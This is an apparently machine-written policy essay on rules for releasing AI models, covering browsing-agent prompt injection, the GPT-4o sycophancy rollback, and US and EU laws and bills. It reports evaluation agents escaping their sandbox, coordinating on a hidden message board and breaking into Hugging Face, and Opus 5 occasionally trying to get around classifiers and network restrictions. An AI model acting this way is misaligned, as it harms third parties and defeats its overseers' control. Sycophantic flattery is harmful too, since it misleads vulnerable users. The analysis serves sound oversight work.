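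Restricting one model may not contain an ability for long. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. It reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, and the restricted Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Opus 5.5 is a cheaper model that Anthropic ranks below Mythos, yet it found more flaws than Mythos 5.1. Its safeguards therefore had to cover an ability that Anthropic was restricting in another model. This is also a problem for rerouting requests to another model, which is safe only if that model is weak enough. Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

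Anthropic also has to notice when a new model needs stronger controls. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams attempted a demanding biology task. Most participants said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what result would have changed it. He doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. A developer that specifies its safeguards in detail can still apply them too late if it hasn't specified what would trigger them.

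### What Anthropic learned from use

Most of the changes after Fable 5's release corrected controls that were too strict. Honest users reveal such mistakes by complaining when a classifier blocks their work, but an attacker who gets past it has good reason to keep quiet. A developer that relies on feedback will therefore hear many more arguments for loosening its safeguards than for tightening them. Staff can correct some of this bias by searching stored data for misuse, but outsiders cannot see what they find.

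In the only publicly known case that led Anthropic to tighten a safeguard, Amazon's researchers found a bypass while testing Fable 5. They found it despite over 1,000 hours of earlier paid searching, which is some evidence that developers learn things from release that earlier tests miss. But the discovery did not depend on millions of people using the model. The researchers could probably have found the same bypass with access a few weeks earlier, which the specification rule would allow under its exception for outside testing.

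Anthropic's treatment of biology also weakens the objection that developers cannot know the right controls in advance. The company blocked first and narrowed the block within two months, much as NIH had done more slowly with recombinant DNA. A developer can meet the rule with a control that is much too broad if it is willing to accept the complaints.

This works only if the hazard belongs to a subject that a classifier can recognise. Anthropic could block biology and still sell a useful programming tool. It would be much harder to block a hazard that arises in ordinary conversation, or from what a model does on its own while carrying out a harmless request.

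## Browsing agents, GPT-4o and a test that escaped: hazards that surfaced in use

The specification rule still has some force when a developer knows about a hazard that no classifier can reliably block, because the developer must admit that it has no adequate control and then delay or narrow the product. The rule does much less about hazards nobody has noticed, since developers won't write controls for them.

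AI companies released web-browsing agents knowing that web pages could mislead the agents. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o without testing for the fault that made the company withdraw it days later. The rule would not cover a third case, from July 2026, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test.

### Browsing agents and prompt injection

A browsing agent is an AI model that uses a web browser for its user, reading pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms, often while logged in to the user's accounts. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or document, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. It might then forward private emails or send money to the attacker.

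In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, became rare once engineers properly used databases' ability to keep commands apart from data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the contents of the web page as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next.

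David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to make attacks less likely and less damaging. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

OpenAI came to a similar view of the problem after releasing ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Security researchers soon showed that hidden text could manipulate the agent, according to Fortune (2025). In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

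The company had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas, and it retrained the agent to resist the attacks that the attacker found. It also designed the agent to ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it specific tasks. This advice is sensible, but it makes users responsible for part of the control, and they usually cannot see the hidden instructions.

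Anthropic released its own agent, an extension for the Chrome browser, more gradually. It began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, who could choose which websites the agent could access. The agent asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites and a few other categories. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those figures were for a mode in which the agent acted without asking, which Anthropic did not recommend. Willison (2025) still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

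Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan in November 2025 and, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, to all paying customers on 18 December. It fully released the extension on 26 August 2026. By then Anthropic was confident enough to let the agent approve its own actions by default, with a classifier checking each one against the user's request.

### Falling failure rates and harder tests

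Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browsing agents at several points:

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
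| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

Failure rates are clearly trending downward. Among the newest models with full safeguards, only Fable 5 had any failures on the last test, at 0.3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic, while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* is more careful and calls prompt injection "a moving target".

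The two rows for Opus 4.5 show why. Attacks on the model with its safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time in November 2025, but 16.7% of the time when Anthropic used stronger attacks in 2026. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but better attacks probably explain most of the gap. If a regulator had required a failure rate below 2% in November 2025, Anthropic could have truthfully shown that it complied, and its customers would still have been exposed to anyone with better attacks. The value of a numerical limit therefore depends on the quality of the test, which somebody has to keep making harder.

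Attackers are also more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

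A result of zero should be interpreted with the same care. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129). But real attackers look for whatever the test left out rather than choosing at random.

Outsiders can at least dispute these figures. According to VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents, OpenAI gave a single prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against its connections to other software, and Google gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

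### What the rule would have done to browsing agents

The weakest version of the specification rule would have allowed the August 2025 pilot, and probably a public release too, because site permissions, confirmation requests and blocked categories are controls an outsider can check. A version that also required evidence of safety would probably have blocked a general release then. Anthropic said it had vulnerabilities to fix first and wanted the failure rate much closer to zero.

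Under the rule, a developer could still have released an agent that reads public pages while logged out, or one that works only on a short list of sites its customer trusts. These limits hold even when the model fails to recognise an attack, so they are easier to specify than a classifier's accuracy. The rule would have pushed developers towards such products, and OpenAI would probably have had to launch Atlas with a narrower agent.

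Narrowing the product makes it less useful, because much of an agent's value comes from access to the user's logged-in accounts. Anthropic's employees found early versions useful for managing calendars, scheduling meetings, drafting email replies, filing routine expense reports and testing website features. The agent can also work in internal dashboards, old business systems and suppliers' portals that have no other connection to an AI model. If a regulator had kept the extension at the pilot stage until the evidence of August 2026 was available, most paying customers would have waited about eight months longer for it. If the regulator had insisted on a complete solution, they might never have got the extension.

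Those losses are mostly time and convenience, whereas a successful attack could cost someone their savings or expose a client's confidential files. A proper comparison would need data on the hours users saved and the losses they suffered, and a test's failure rate measures neither. I think a reasonable regulator would have allowed the pilot, kept logged-in access narrow through 2025, and widened it as the results improved. Anthropic's schedule was close to this, though the company opened the extension to all paying customers rather early.

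Anthropic also ran the pilot because, it argued, internal testing could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. Anthropic now adds successful attacks found through real-world monitoring to its training library, along with attacks from its own automated systems and outside testers. The rule allows such a pilot as the first step of a staged release.

### The GPT-4o update

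In April 2025 GPT-4o was a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The next one, rolled out on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as giving people flattering or agreeable answers to win their approval, without improving the answers. The updated model praised users too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health.

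OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results that generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
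| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI relied on the trial's favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was an ordinary staged release. It failed because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the fault improved the results.

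The training had a similar problem. Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would not necessarily have revealed their combined effect.

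OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days from the start of the rollout.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and give direct feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would change its training techniques and instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

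### Why the rule would have missed the flattery

OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update gave GPT-4o no obvious new ability, so the company would have had little reason to treat it as a novel capability. If the rule had applied anyway, OpenAI would probably have listed its existing controls against malicious users. Those controls were working, but sycophancy put ordinary people asking for advice at risk.

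OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company did not foresee that this update would cause it, and the release process included no test for it.

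A more demanding version of the rule might therefore have caught the problem. If OpenAI had turned each prohibition in the Model Spec into a requirement, as the AI Security Institute suggests for usage policies, and had to name a test for each one, somebody would have noticed that the line about sycophancy had no test. The method works only for hazards that someone has written down, but those probably include many that surprise a company's release team.

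Specifying controls before release would not have helped with another part of the problem, which was that the hazard grew as people changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before. Flattery is much more serious in an answer about leaving a marriage or stopping a medicine than in one about spreadsheets. A list of controls that was complete when GPT-4o first came out, in May 2024, could have been incomplete by the following spring without any change to the model.

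Monitoring and a quick way to withdraw a model protect people from hazards like this better than a list does. Both worked in April 2025, partly because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version, and partly because the flattery was obvious. A weekend of feedback would not have revealed a subtler fault that made lonely users a little more dependent on the chatbot each month.

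### The evaluation that broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. During the tests, agents running on those models escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to stay on, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. No person had told them to attack anyone, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing its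 answers.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week of activity. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The exact numbers may be somewhat off, but OpenAI's own account of the main events matches the report's.

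The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face's systems had not been released. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release and has since deactivated. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, with what the company called its "most robust safety stack to date". Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, confirmed the general release the next day. The attack was under way by 11 July.

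The public had a version of Sol with safeguards while OpenAI was testing copies without them. The company had deliberately switched off the usual protections to measure the most that the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. The released product's controls did not protect Hugging Face, because the test ran without them.

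### A deadline before the test

The specification rule would not have applied here, since nobody outside OpenAI was using the agents. The rule could even make such accidents more likely. To specify controls for a dangerous ability, a developer has to find out how dangerous it is, which often means testing the model with its safeguards off.

The recombinant DNA guidelines set a better deadline for this kind of work, because they required containment before an experiment began, even if it would never lead to a product. An AI version would require a developer to specify containment measures before starting a risky test or a long training run. It would have to cover training because OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training runs in May.

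OpenAI could have specified its containment measure, which was a set of isolated computers that it had tested and approved beforehand. The isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in a program that OpenAI had provided on those computers for installing software. As with the 787's battery, the control depended on a wrong assumption about one component.

A second safeguard, monitoring, might have limited the damage. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning that many of its models produce as they work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. People had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board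 and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI has since adopted rules that an outside inspector could check. It requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company also stopped some training while it strengthened its systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost.

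Other developers need similar rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions when used inside the company. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic says they were aimed at finishing the user's task. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 attempts per million outputs.

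A rule on internal tests would be harder to enforce than one on releases. Anyone can see that a company has put a model on sale, but a regulator would have to inspect the company, or rely on its reports, to know what it was running in private. Outside testers would need to meet the same standard. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a security company testing its models, had misconfigured an evaluation and given the models access to the public internet. The specification rule's exception for outside testing should therefore apply only if the tester has first specified how it will contain the model.

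## AI laws and bills that come close to the rule

Lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Several American bills would also let the government examine a model before release or stop it afterwards. No law in force or main 2026 bill in Congress appears to state the specification rule exactly.

These measures differ in what triggers the developer's duty, whether it matters that a capability is new, whether the developer must specify controls before release, who judges the controls, and what happens if they are missing.

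### Laws and orders in force

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that refuse to sign it must comply by other means.

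Signatories write a report on each model's risks and safety measures before putting it on the market, and they normally give it to the European Commission by the day of release. The model does not need the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Signatories also promise to hold back a model if they cannot determine that its risks are acceptable. These provisions come closer to the specification rule than any American law. Their main weakness is that the Commission may not read the report until customers are already using the model.

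California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish a safety framework, violates its framework or misrepresents its risks. But no official decides whether the framework is good enough, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

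New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law largely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, and describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

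Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and that the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

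| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also depend on revenue | Similar to California | Certain advanced models |
| Does novelty matter? | Partly; duties are lighter for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | A new or substantially modified model needs a report | Similar to California | Covers new models |
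| Must the developer specify controls before release? | Yes, in a report on the model | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | No |
| Who judges them? | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | The developer | The developer | Agencies can examine the model but not refuse it |
| What if they are missing? | The signatory must hold back or restrict the model | Fines for breaking the publication duties or the developer's own framework | Similar to California, with higher fines for repeat violations | No penalty |

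### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft covers topics ranging from model safety to the effects of AI on workers. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

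The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

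- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish a report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

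The duty to report applies to new models rather than new abilities. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a change such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature counts as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This suits staged release because each important step can require another report. But if users discovered a dangerous ability in an old model, the developer would have to publish a new report only if it changed how it deployed the model.

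The bill is vague about controls. It defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and lists nine subjects that the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must explain how it reviews "such mitigation" before deciding to deploy a model, but none of the nine items requires it to say what the mitigation is. California's law does have an item on applying mitigations. The Commerce Department could require developers to specify their mitigations, because the bill gives it 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks.

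#### Weighing benefits against risks

The verification organisations would assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A control that cost $1 billion and cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent $9 billion in expected damage, but this definition would not require it. A model with large enough benefits could pass with no controls. The specification rule would still require the developer to name a control for the hazard.

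The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to a company with a strong incentive to release it. The objection is fair even for the largest developers, because a verification organisation can recommend corrections but cannot veto a release. The organisation must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the bill does not let the Secretary suspend a model merely because the organisation finds its controls inadequate.

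#### Hazards that the definitions leave out

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it listed cyberattacks only if the model carried them out without meaningful human oversight. Helping a criminal write exploits would not have counted, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview two months earlier largely because of that danger. The July bill added help with cyber weapons.

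The sponsors corrected the omission in seven weeks because they were still drafting the bill. After passage, only Congress could have added to the list. The list still does not cover sycophancy, because the harm from flattery would be spread over many separate conversations.

The sponsors also narrowed what developers must report. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The July bill replaced this with harm from a catastrophic risk and added some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would arguably have been reportable in June but probably not in July, because nobody was hurt. A regulator needs reports of such harmless failures to know whether specified controls work.

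The size threshold has a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency improvements when they review the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but lets them only raise it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for an ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Developers could then build equally dangerous models without any duties under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, suggests letting officials lower the threshold.

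#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day.

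Under this arrangement the government has to prove danger, whereas the specification rule requires the developer to show that it has controls. Proving danger is difficult because test results are often ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its scaling policy. An emergency power is still useful alongside the rule because it covers internal use, which the rule does not. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment requirements to the bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

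#### State laws

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would probably block a state from adopting the specification rule, since filing a list of controls is a form of transparency.

The June draft had a broader ban that expired after three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of the ban. His conclusion matters for the rule because a weak federal law could prevent a state from trying a stronger one.

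### Bills on access, shutdown and blocked releases

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the trigger closest to a test of dangerous capability. It would apply to any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would determine which abilities qualify.

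The developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. Releasing the model without doing so could cost the developer at least $100,000 a day, though it would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. After receiving the model, the agency would offer security guidance, but the developer could ignore it and would not have to specify any controls.

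A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would itself specify one control, a "kill switch", for developers of the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. A shutdown mechanism is useful for many hazards, including unforeseen ones, so it makes sense to require it of everyone. However, it works only on copies the developer controls, and it does not prevent the first harm.

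According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Without a text, it is unclear whether the government could block a release because a safety control was missing.

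Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) adds that the government would have to prove its case to a court, and that the organisations evaluating developers would not need a licence. The bill is less demanding than Anthropic's earlier scaling policies, which put the burden of proof on the company.

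On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy said that developers of the most powerful systems should be able to prove they have "done their homework" before large numbers of people use them, which is close to the idea behind the rule. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text.

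| Bill and last known status | Trigger | Does novelty matter? | Must the developer specify controls before release? | Who judges them? | What if they are missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act; in committee | More than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | A new or substantially modified model needs a report | Only in general terms | The developer; the largest also need a licensed verifier | Fines for breaking the bill's duties; suspension only for imminent catastrophe |
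| Warner's bill; text from July | High performance at dangerous tasks | Not directly | No | The NSA gives voluntary guidance | No penalty; fines only for denying access |
| Lieu and Moran's bill; introduced in July | Officials would decide | Not reported | A shutdown mechanism | Homeland Security | Fines |
| Senate draft; no text by mid-September | The most advanced capabilities | Not reported | Not reported | The government, subject to court challenge | Possibly a blocked release |
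| Anthropic's draft; circulated in October | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A court, if the government seeks to block a model | A block only for imminent catastrophe |
| SAFE AI Act; outline in November | Frontier models | Not reported | A safety framework | Outside reviewers | Civil penalties; an emergency stop |

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several researchers have asked whether a regulator should approve advanced AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell find four reasons why simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly.

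An AI regulator would find it harder than a drug regulator to define what it is approving, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions, a web browser or a little extra training. The specification rule partly addresses this problem, because a developer can specify controls for a particular combination of model, tools and users. Any important change to that combination would need a new specification.

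Drug trials also measure harms that researchers can mostly anticipate, at least by type. With AI, people may not know which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are. This is a serious problem for any list of controls. It also complicates approval, since a regulator can't design a test for a harm nobody has thought of.

A drug's harms fall mainly on the patient, but the risks of AI can spread, like those of genetically modified organisms. A thief can copy a model's weights, and an attacker can use a model against people who never chose to use it. Approving a model for a small group of customers may therefore put many others at risk.

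Finally, many companies may share responsibility for one AI product. One might train the model, another adapt it, and a third connect it to customers' accounts. A law would have to assign each control to the company that can operate it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they think governments should first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approval regulation, would address some of these problems by involving the regulator earlier. It would cover only the largest AI projects, which would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a certification basis, a term from aviation for the requirements that a particular design must meet.

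That is a good way to handle novelty because the requirements can be adapted to what the model turns out to be able to do, and the developer can still change the model to meet them. According to the proposal, one of its main difficulties is specifying when a model is ready for deployment. An early agreement can also be wrong, as when the certification plan for the Boeing 787's battery left out the most important test. A certification basis for AI should therefore stay open to correction after both sides have signed it.

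The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, drew a more favourable lesson from the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended approval gates at important stages of a model's life and continued oversight after sale. Developers would have to prove their models were safe, and regulators would examine the evidence directly instead of relying on companies' summaries. Industry fees would help fund the regulator. The proposal is much more demanding than the specification rule, but both put the burden of proof on the developer.

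### Political discretion, delay and the missing standard

Critics of this approach, including the Center for Data Innovation and the Cato Institute, worry that approval would give officials too much discretion, delay useful products and require companies to meet a safety standard that nobody has published.

The worry about discretion is justified, because an official who can refuse a release for any reason can also punish a company for its politics or favour its competitor. A statute can reduce this danger by limiting what officials may consider. Under the specification rule, officials would consider only whether the developer had covered the known hazards, whether its controls could be checked, and whether the tests supported them. They would also have to give written reasons for their decision, which the developer could challenge in a quick appeal.

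The FRONTIER Act has useful protections against arbitrary suspensions. The sponsors' summary describes its emergency power as the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid these protections by giving another reason, such as export control, so a law meant to end arbitrary suspensions would also have to cover their other powers to restrict models.

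The objection that review would delay releases is harder to answer. The FDA took about eleven months to authorise Abbott's glucose and ketone monitor, while Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A review as slow as the FDA's would usually finish after the model was out of date. It would also postpone the model's benefits, including those for people who use it to repair software.

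The rule can limit the delay in three ways. It applies only to novel capabilities, so most updates would not need a review. A developer could hold back only the new ability and release the rest of the model immediately, as Anthropic did with biology. The law could also let a release go ahead if officials raised no reasoned objection by a deadline, as the EU does for traditional foods. But a short deadline works only if the agency has enough skilled staff to finish the review, and even then there would still be some delay.

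Some people who favour regulation agree with the critics about the missing standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework published by OpenAI and found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist.

The weaker forms of the specification rule can avoid part of this problem. A developer can describe what a control is meant to stop, and how it tested the control, before anyone agrees on how safe a whole model must be. To apply the strongest form, a regulator must also decide how good the evidence must be. The regulator could publish provisional standards for well-understood hazards first, as NIH did for recombinant DNA, and revise them on a fixed schedule. For other hazards the problem remains, and applicants would have to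 accept a case-by-case judgement.

### Whether a regulator could do the work

An agency can also be too weak. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act provides no money for the new Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the system. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official for no fixed term. The office could not demand documents or compel testimony, so after an incident it would have only a short report and whatever else the developer chose to disclose. The 787 investigation would have been much less useful if the NTSB had depended on what Boeing volunteered.

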